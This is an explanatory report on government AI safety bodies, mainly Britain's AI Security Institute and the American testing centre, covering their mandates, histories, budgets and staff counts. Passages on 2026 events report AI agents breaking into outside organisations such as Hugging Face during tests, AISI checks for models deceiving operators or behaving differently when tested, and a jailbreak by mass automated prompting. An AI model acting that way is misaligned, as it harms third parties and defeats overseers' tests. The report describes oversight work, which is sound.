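# Government programmes on AI safety and AI risk: which exist and how large they are

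## What government AI safety bodies do and how they came about

Government AI safety bodies test the most capable AI models, fund research into the dangers these models pose, or enforce rules on the companies that build them. The British government set up the first in 2023. The United States followed within the year, and other governments in Europe, Asia and North America did so later. Some people claim that no major government is working on the threat from AI. Whether they are right depends on these bodies' purposes, their powers over companies, and the size of their budgets and staff.

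### Models, tests and two kinds of risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which many governments endorsed, gives a definition that covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems that could do serious harm. Because this definition depends on today's models, the set of frontier models keeps changing, and a body that tests them must keep testing new ones. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of its own testing body, acknowledges that the term is contested.

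An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures a company adds to stop a model from helping with harmful acts such as building a weapon or carrying out a break-in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which spent five months building and securing "Zero Energy", a simulated computer network for a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack on the network. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and had no human help.

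The network in this test had no human defenders, and AISI ran the models without the safeguards that normally keep them from assisting in attacks. The test therefore measured the models' raw ability, not what a member of the public could do with the released product or whether a defended network would have withstood the attack. AISI considers the result a lower bound on that ability, because the models did original security research of a kind its staff had not seen before, and it suspects they can do more.

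The UK government defined an evaluation in 2023 as a systematic assessment that has no pass mark and does not affect whether a company may release the model. It also said that its AI Safety Institute would not declare any system "safe".

Most of these bodies divide the dangers into two kinds. Misuse risk is harm done by people using AI, for example in cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. Loss-of-control risk is harm done by AI systems acting against the intentions of those responsible for them. The same ability may create both risks. A model that can break into a network is a misuse risk in the hands of a criminal and a loss-of-control risk if it breaks in against its operator's intentions, so one cyber test can bear on both. Loss of control also calls for its own tests, and the 2023 paper lists the "abilities and tendencies" they should look for: deceiving human operators, making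 copies of itself without help, and adapting when people try to intervene. Tendencies are harder to test than abilities. A tester can set a task to find out whether a model is able to deceive, but has to watch what it does when nobody has asked for deception to find out whether it is inclined to.

The distinction matters in any count of government work, because a body may have many staff working on one risk and none on the other.

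### Four kinds of public body

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the standard example of a testing institute. It examines leading models before and after release. By its own account, it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

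The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. As a regulator, it does not rely on companies' goodwill. Companies are legally required to follow its rules, whereas refusing to work with a testing institute only harms a company's relationship with government.

Research funders pay scientists, mostly outside government, to work on the dangers of AI or on remedies for them. AISI is also a funder, with more than £15 million to give in grants, and its research covers subjects such as alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended). A careless count would include such an organisation twice, because it is two kinds of body.

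The last kind, the coordinating office, gets departments to work together but does no testing or funding of its own. In October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating office under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, and its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the chief technology officer of the Department of War.

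It is debatable how far the Force is a safety body. Trump said its task was to keep America in the lead, and he has called warnings about AI a hoax. But according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the Force has 120 days to write recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, a remit that sounds more like safety work.

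### From a taskforce to a family of institutes

Government AI safety bodies trace back to 24 April 2023, when the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. "Foundation model" was then the usual term for a large model trained on very broad data. Safety was only part of the taskforce's purpose. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said the money would go into infrastructure for these models and into buying them for public services, so that Britain would have "sovereign" capabilities. They modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce.

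The emphasis moved to safety research in June, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made this the first priority for the coming months, before a summit that Britain was to host that autumn. It also recorded a promise from AI companies to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, and AISI's access still depends on promises like this.

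By the autumn ministers were calling the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, as Donelan told a House of Lords committee (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The taskforce's researchers formed the core of the new body, while its work on AI in public services and on national capability stayed in the department. The taskforce's £100 million is therefore an unclear measure of safety spending. Ministers cited it in November as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, but in April they had announced it as money for building and buying AI as well.

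The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They also undertook to develop "relevant public sector capability", which the institutes provide.

A second statement, on testing, had fewer participants. The UK government (2023) listed ten countries, the European Union and ten company names, including Anthropic and xAI, but not China. According to the UK government's record, the governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. They tied that role to each country's existing laws, so the statement gave no one new powers over companies.

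The United States announced its institute at the same summit, on 1 November (National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST], 2023), days after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The institute was placed within NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and its tasks reflect this. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) lists standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and testing environments for researchers. The Americans started with a standards agency and a consortium of outside organisations, whereas the British had started with a team of researchers and a promise of access to models.

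Other countries followed in 2024, and in November of that year the institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides the United Kingdom with bodies like AISI, including France and Japan, and say many of these bodies were founded with British help. The count may include countries whose institutes did not yet have staff or money. It is linked to a British government notice that world leaders had agreed to launch the network, and a government can join a network before it staffs or funds an institute.

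### What the new names changed

The word "safety" began to disappear from the names of these bodies in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would gain a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's remit, since the 2023 paper had made "societal impacts", including bias and discrimination, one of four priorities for testing.

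AISI continued to work on loss of control after the change. Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Three of the seven examples in AISI's later list of research areas (alignment, control and autonomy) concern systems that do not do what their operators want. The list also includes some of the social questions, under the headings of human influence and societal resilience.

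In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government's attention was moving to the use of frontier AI in defence. Kyle's letter describes the partnership more narrowly, as a joint assessment of what models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. The complaint about bias is better supported, since the government said outright that it was dropping the subject.

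In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a draft press release that used that name and listed largely the same responsibilities. Lutnick spoke of ending "censorship and regulations", but the tasks listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* still included voluntary agreements with companies and testing models for national security risks. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the main role as "more or less the same".

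The centre did gain two new jobs, assessing rival countries' AI and guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Its testing was now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. Loss of control is not among the examples, but the wording does not exclude it.

Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objects that the centre now puts industry first and no longer addresses discrimination. She says this narrowing of focus began earlier, under Biden, when a proposed working group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

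The American body changed its name again in 2026, because an executive order of late September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, which refers to what the law already calls artificial intelligence. The term in American government documents therefore differs from researchers' "superintelligence", which means a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. CAISI is now CAISSI, and the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word that of 2025, with "SI" for "AI". The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

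### The events of 2026

These bodies were in the news in 2026 because models became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own and because companies' own agents (models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps) broke into outside systems during tests. In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Both companies were testing for hacking skill, which is a concern mostly because people could misuse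 it, but the systems themselves acted outside the bounds of the test. Human attackers were using AI as well. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department among the recent targets of AI-assisted attacks, though in the British case Prime Minister Andy Burnham said only that there were signs AI tools might have helped, according to Moise (2026) in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie*. CAISSI has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day he said that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

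The count describes these bodies as of December 2026, but with this much attention on them, they keep changing. In October the White House was planning to move three senior officials out of CAISSI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days, counted from its announcement, end around the beginning of February 2027.

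## How to decide what counts and how to read the figures

The number of government AI safety bodies depends on what qualifies as one. Their size is easy to get wrong because headlines can present a budget request, a spending ceiling and a total for several years in the same way.

### Four tests for inclusion

We count a public body if its written mandate includes risk from advanced AI, it has its own staff or funding, and it is operating in December 2026.

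A body counts as "public" if a government, or an organisation of governments, set it up and controls it. This excludes METR, a private group that does much the same work as a testing institute. Including private groups and universities that work on government grants would count the same money twice, once when the government pays it out and once when the researchers receive it. A rule limited to national governments would exclude the AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission.

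The mandate test is harder to apply because officials do not always describe a body's mandate in the same way. A mandate is the set of tasks that a law, an executive order or a minister's decision gives to a body. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for its testing centre, then called CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre might fail the test on that list alone, but it passes because its official tasks include testing models for national security risks, and official tasks carry more weight than a presentation.

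It would be excluded if risk had to be a body's only purpose. If the mandate had to cover loss of control, AISI would still count, but the American centre might not, because the examples in its mandate are all of misuse. A looser rule that counted any public work on making AI reliable would add the rest of NIST's AI research and similar work at other standards agencies.

Requiring a programme to have staff or money excludes bodies that exist only on paper. The Super Intelligence Force is a hard case because its leaders also hold senior posts elsewhere, so it counts only if it has other employees or a budget. Requiring both staff and money would exclude research funds run by a larger agency's employees, and new institutes that have a director but no budget yet. The claim to be judged is that no major government is *working* on the threat, so a country that has only announced an institute should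 not count.

The last condition, that the body is operating now, mainly prevents double entries. Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute were earlier forms of AISI, so all four names count as one entry. Dropping the condition would add abolished and planned bodies. Tightening it to require recent published work would penalise any testing body that gives its most important findings to ministers or companies in confidence. NIST proposes a publication measure of this kind for its own centre, the number of testing reports published in a year.

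### The narrow count and the broad count

The narrow count covers AI safety institutes and other units dedicated to risk from advanced AI, such as AISI and the American testing centre. The broad count adds regulators such as the AI Office, public research funds, and the AI-related parts of cyber and biological defence. It uses the looser version of the mandate test, under which the work must bear on risks from AI, but addressing them need not be its main purpose.

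The narrow count understates how much governments do about AI risk because it leaves out work that reduces misuse risk, such as protecting hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The broad count includes much cyber and biological defence that would go on if advanced AI did not exist, so it overstates how much governments do because of AI.

To limit the overstatement, the broad count includes only the AI programme of a large agency, not the agency's whole budget. Likewise, the narrow count can include a unit inside a regulator, without the rest of the regulator, if the unit works only on the risks of advanced models. A body that does two jobs gets one entry, so AISI's grants count under AISI and not under a separate research fund.

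### Reading a budget

American budgets go through more stages than most headlines suggest. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) describes the process for NIST. The president sends Congress a request, committees in both chambers write their own versions, the chambers reconcile them, and the president signs the result. NIST then drafts a spend plan, and it receives the money only after the Commerce Department and the White House budget office have reviewed the plan and Congress has approved it.

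The amount Congress approves can differ greatly from the amount the president requests. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the president requested $831.9 million for NIST and Congress approved $1,847.1 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The president signed the funding bill on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

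Where a legislature votes money each year, the appropriation is the figure to use. A request is only what the executive wanted. An authorisation is easier to mistake for funding because it is a law that includes a sum, but it only permits spending up to that sum, so a programme can be authorised for years without receiving any money.

An appropriation differs from spending. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the agency's AI appropriation for fiscal 2025 at $51.0 million, of which NIST obligated $38.2 million, meaning it committed that amount to salaries, contracts, grants and other costs. For fiscal 2026, the appropriation was $56.0 million and planned obligations were $70.0 million. Obligations can exceed the appropriation because Congress lets NIST carry unspent research money forward. Using appropriations throughout avoids counting this money twice, once in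 the year Congress voted it and again in the year NIST committed it.

"Up to" before a sum means it is a maximum, and the body may receive less or nothing, while "no less than" means it is a minimum. Either figure can stand in for a budget if nothing better exists, as long as the qualifier is kept, but an agency's own statement of how much money a unit has is better evidence.

Multi-year totals cause a different kind of error. The £100 million for Britain's taskforce was one announced sum, while AISI's £66 million is for a single year. A reader who compared the two directly would wrongly conclude that Britain had cut its spending by a third. Dividing a total by the number of years it covers gives a rough yearly figure, but if the government doesn't state that number, the total can't be used in yearly comparisons.

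When a government announces a fund jointly with companies or charities, only the public share counts. Company money also carries a possible conflict of interest, since a company may be paying for research on its own products. If the split is unpublished, the whole sum can appear only with a note that part of it is private.

Computing access given in kind is harder still to value in money. It may be time on a public supercomputer or credit with a cloud company, and its value depends on whether the estimate uses the list price, a discounted price or the cost of running the machines. Recording the access itself beside the budget, in hours or numbers of chips, is safer. Leaving it out would be a mistake, because research on large models needs a lot of computing, and an institute with free use of a national supercomputer can do more than its budget alone would pay for.

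### Reading a staff number

Two institutes that both report "100 staff" may differ a good deal in size, because one may count people, including part-timers, while the other counts full-time equivalents (FTEs). The House Science Committee (2026) explains one FTE as the regular hours a full-time employee works in a year. A count of authorised posts may also include vacancies. NIST's AI work as a whole had 93 posts but 82 FTEs in its fiscal 2026 budget.

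The expansion of the testing centre planned in NIST's request for fiscal 2027 could correctly be reported as 34, 29 or 25 staff, depending on the measure. The plan has 34 new posts, of which 29 are scientific or technical and five are for management, analysis or support. NIST converts the 34 posts to 25 FTEs by deducting a quarter for "lapse", an allowance for the time that posts stand empty.

AISI's figure of more than 100 technical staff understates its size, unlike a count of posts, which can overstate it. The figure omits everyone who works on policy, administration or communications, so comparing it with the total staff of a regulator that employs many lawyers would make AISI look too small.

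Secondees, people on loan from another employer, are easy to count twice. They should be counted under the body where they work, even if the lender still pays them. Those on loan from AI companies need a separate note, because they may be working for the body that tests their employer's models.

FTEs are the best basis for comparison, and headcount is the next best. Authorised posts are a last resort, useful mainly for showing how large a government intends a body to become.

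### Legal power and access to models

Funding and staff numbers do not measure what a body can make a company do. A small regulator that can demand documents and impose fines may change companies' behaviour more than a large institute that depends on their goodwill.

A testing body's access to models is separate from its power. It may get a model months before release or on the same day as the public, with the safeguards on or off. A better-funded institute with only the public versions of OpenAI's models could not have run AISI's "Zero Energy" test. Power and access have no common unit, so each entry has to describe them in words.

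### The $55 million for NIST

In spring 2026, the website Granted AI published several articles about a large new sum for AI safety, including *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). Another, *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), went further and reported that the whole $55 million was for the testing centre.

The $55 million for AI at NIST comes from the explanatory statement, in which the negotiators set out how agencies are to divide the money, not from the law itself. Congress voted a single sum of $1,249,239,000 for NIST's research account, with no separate line for AI, in the law printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for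 NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to "expand on" that work through the testing centre. The negotiators did not describe either sum as money for AI safety.

NIST's own documents then supply the figures for what each part of the agency received:

| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | What it covers | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| $1,847.1 million | All of NIST, including $663.2 million for outside projects that members of Congress chose | Neither count |
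| $843.9 million | NIST's laboratory programmes | Neither count |
| $56.0 million | All of NIST's AI research and measurement | Broad count |
| $11.0 million | The testing centre | Narrow count, and already inside the $56.0 million |

The narrow count uses the $11.0 million that Gates and Szakal gave for the centre in their June 2026 slides, because the centre is the only part of NIST's AI work that qualifies as a dedicated unit. This is slightly above the $10 million ceiling, most likely because the ceiling applied only to the expansion and the centre already had some money. The figure overstates spending on safety work, since it includes the centre's assessments of foreign competitors.

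The other $45.0 million pays for AI work outside the centre. NIST says its AI programme aims to consistently measure the "performance, reliability, and security" of AI systems. Some of this work concerns dangerous models and some would be just as useful for an ordinary business product, but the budget does not separate the two. The $56.0 million therefore goes into the broad count as an upper limit. Putting the headline's $55 million into the narrow count would make the centre look five times its real size.

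Accounts of the same money often contain smaller errors. Almeida divides it into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for research that includes "the AI Safety Institute's work", but the AI Safety Institute is the centre's old name, so the same body appears in both parts. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote of "up to $55 million", which presents a minimum as a maximum. In a letter to House appropriators that April, ARI (2026) and its allies gave both sums without a qualifier. Doubleday, in *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts*, avoided the main error by saying the money was for research in areas such as AI, cybersecurity and quantum technology.

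The growth in NIST's total also does not show how its research funding changed. The total rose by $690.2 million from fiscal 2025, with nearly all of the increase going to the outside projects, while funding for the laboratories fell by $13.3 million.

The timeline in Gates and Szakal's June slides showed NIST's spend plan still under review in the executive branch more than eight months into the fiscal year. The $11.0 million is the centre's budget for the year and does not measure how much the centre had spent by then.

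## The United Kingdom

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) clearly belongs in the narrow count, but a growing number of programmes around it are harder to classify. Clark (2025), then a minister, described AISI's official mandate to Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*. AISI researches the risks of advanced AI and their potential impacts, and develops ways to reduce them, so that governments have a scientific understanding of the technology. Its mandate does not include writing or enforcing rules.

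### AISI's place in government

AISI began 2026 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July, on his first day as prime minister. Ruth Anderson, a minister, then told the House of Lords that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The government argued in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) that technology is the foundation of industry and public services and should not have its own ministry.

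The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but worried people who depend on its work. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, said that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, long enough for three generations of frontier models. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Anderson replied to the peers that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. That does little to keep specialists from leaving, and AISI would struggle to replace them. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

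Several of AISI's leaders came from those companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, interim director in the first half of the year, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By late November AISI had two directors.

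Recruiting from industry brings in knowledge that ministries rarely have, but also creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, and sold his stake after he joined.

AISI researches both misuse and loss of control. To assess loss-of-control risk, it tests models for abilities such as doing AI research and manipulating people. It also looks for ways to control a system that does not fully behave as intended, and studies whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour during it. This affects all of AISI's other results, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer than it is.

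### From access to published result

AISI has no legal right to see unreleased models, so it relies on access agreements, which it has secured with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). In return, AISI tells the companies what its testers have found, and they try to fix the problems and report back.

The Star described one such test, of safeguards against biological weapons. Four AISI experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. In another test, the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. These results show what a determined attacker with special tools could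 obtain, and a casual user would probably have received only refusals.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It tested what the model could do and released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

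In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister confirmed that AISI had tested Mythos and said that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in testing. A model that can find flaws may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, which requires getting into a network and working through it towards a target. AISI tests this ability with a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster.

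The test is demanding because it has 32 steps and one failure can end the attack. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, with no second tries, would complete all 32 in only about one attempt in five. At 99% per step, it would succeed in nearly three attempts out of four. A long test can therefore separate two models that would get almost the same score on short exercises. The comparison with a human's 20 hours measures only the speed of a successful attack, and a fast model may still fail often.

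AISI had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, and more than 30 by the time of DSIT's annual report in July. It publishes some of the results and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot judge all of its work. It gives away many of its testing tools, including Inspect, a software package other researchers can use to run their own evaluations.

Accounts differ on how much the companies show the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI says on its website that it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The Star reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both may be accurate if the companies describe their methods in general terms and withhold the details. In that case, AISI can establish that a model behaves dangerously but often cannot determine why.

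### AISI's budget

Published figures for AISI's funding range from £66 million to £360 million, mostly because they cover different periods. The 2023 figure of £100 million was a single sum for AISI's predecessor, and safety was only part of its purpose.

The £240 million comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reported it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT's annual report places it in the research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. DSIT called the money "continued investment", so it pays for AISI's existing work as well as any growth. The same review set day-to-day budgets for only three years, as DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* shows, but applying that period to the £240 million would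 wrongly give £80 million a year.

AISI gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, which is £6 million more than the annual average of the £240 million over four years. The £240 million may be spread unevenly, or AISI may have some money from elsewhere. Parliament's votes do not show which, because they cover broad headings, and the one that includes AI also pays for broadband and two regulators. With no separate appropriation to use, this report counts AISI at £66 million a year and does not add the £240 million, which is largely the same money.

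The Star's figure of £360 million is a multi-year total. It happens to equal the £240 million plus the £120 million that the government announced in October 2026, but the article appeared months before that announcement. The 2023 and 2025 sums add up to slightly less, £340 million. The article compares its multi-year total with about $10 million for the American centre "this year", which exaggerates the difference.

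The extra £120 million appears to be new. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls it "additional". The technology trade association techUK also treated the Budget's money for AI security as new, but described the quantum funding as repackaged. techUK had lobbied for the AISI increase, as its *Budget Bytes* (2026) acknowledges, but its judgement is more credible because it was willing to call other money old.

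Neither gave the years that the £120 million covers, although HM Treasury did so for a smaller item in the same package, £23 million over three years for research on AI and the economy. If the £120 million covered the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have a little over £100 million a year. Without a published timetable, the £120 million can only be listed separately from the £66 million, as an addition with no dates.

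AISI also has priority access to national public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use them too, and AISI's share is unknown.

### AISI's staff

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from January, gives a figure of over 100 researchers at AISI. DSIT's annual report has "over 100 technical staff". The Star reported roughly 100 employees in total, but this is probably the number of technical staff, since AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The entry therefore uses "more than 100 technical staff" as a minimum.

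### The Alignment Project and other research grants

AISI's main fund for outside researchers is the Alignment Project, which supports work on making advanced AI systems act as intended. According to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, more than £27 million was available by February 2026, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers may also get computing time and advice from AISI's scientists. DSIT planned a second round for the summer.

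Part of the £27 million is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds are also backers, but DSIT did not say how much each was giving, so governments are paying at most the remaining £21.4 million. The British share is smaller still because Australia's AI Safety Institute is also a backer. AISI's figure for all its grants, more than £15 million, is a better guide to the British share.

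OpenAI and Anthropic are funding this research through AISI, which also tests their models, and this adds to the usual conflict of interest in company funding. The conflict is limited because the money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for AISI's testing, but a company could still pressure AISI by threatening to withdraw from the fund. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and several university professors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

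AISI runs a smaller Challenge Fund of £5 million for research on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Each project can receive up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that funds research into mathematical ways to guarantee that an AI system will stay within set limits. The programme belongs in the broad count because it is a public research fund. ARIA as a whole spent £152 million in 2025–26 and has £1.2 billion for the following four years, but these totals cover many fields of science and should not be used as the programme's budget. ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, and that contribution should not be counted again under Safeguarded AI.

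### The October 2026 Budget

HM Treasury announced most of its AI security measures on 24 October, four days before the Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Apart from AISI's £120 million, most of the package is for defence against biological threats and cyberattacks.

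| Budget item | Sum | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Narrow count |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Narrow count, once it is operating |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Broad count, once it is operating |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Broad count, as an upper limit |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Broad count |
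| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Broad count, once it is operating |

The National Agentic Security Unit is the new body closest to AISI's work. It is meant to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security (2026), which reported the £40 million from the Budget. These presumably include events like those of July, when companies' agents broke into outside organisations during tests. AISI tries to find dangerous behaviour in advance, whereas this unit would respond after an incident. It would be a dedicated programme on loss-of-control risk, but it does not count yet because the Budget money is for setting it up. HM Treasury's announcement and techUK's list of highlights both omit the unit, so the figure needs to be confirmed in the Budget documents.

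The £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative consists of the new lab and the money for surveillance and countermeasures. The lab will mainly be a user of AI, applying it to detect and track biological threats. It may also study threats that more powerful AI could create, but the government has not yet detailed the lab's remit, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

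The other £65 million would be useful even if advanced AI did not exist, because a medical countermeasure works equally well against a natural outbreak and a pathogen made with a chatbot's help. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. That maximum is twice the lab's public funding, but neither count includes the credits because they are private, in kind and not guaranteed to reach the full amount.

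The Cyber Shield is a project of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, "red" AI agents will search for weaknesses while "blue" agents defend against attacks in real time. The NCSC says the project is needed because attackers using AI can now do in minutes what once took weeks. Such attacks are a misuse risk, so the broad count includes the Cyber Shield. Of its £60 million, £25 million is a fund for British AI and cyber companies, which is partly industrial policy. The vulnerability centre, also at the NCSC, will use AI tools to find weak points in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

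techUK added up the AI security measures and arrived at more than £415 million. Less than a third of that, AISI's £120 million, belongs in the narrow count. Professional Security also reported £154 million for cyber defences. This probably includes the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, which together cost £130 million, so adding it to them would count most of the money twice.

The broad count for the United States includes all of NIST's AI measurement work, so counting Britain the same way would add some smaller programmes. DSIT's January progress report lists an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI products and a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory.

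### Criticism and plans for legislation

Critics most often fault AISI for having no statutory powers. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would grant it such powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this approach, a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees AI in banks.

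Point-of-use regulation works less well for a frontier model that causes harm before anyone uses it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a company's own tests, when no hospital or bank was using them. Clark's answer concerned "most" systems, which left room to treat frontier models differently, but it contained no promise of new powers for AISI.

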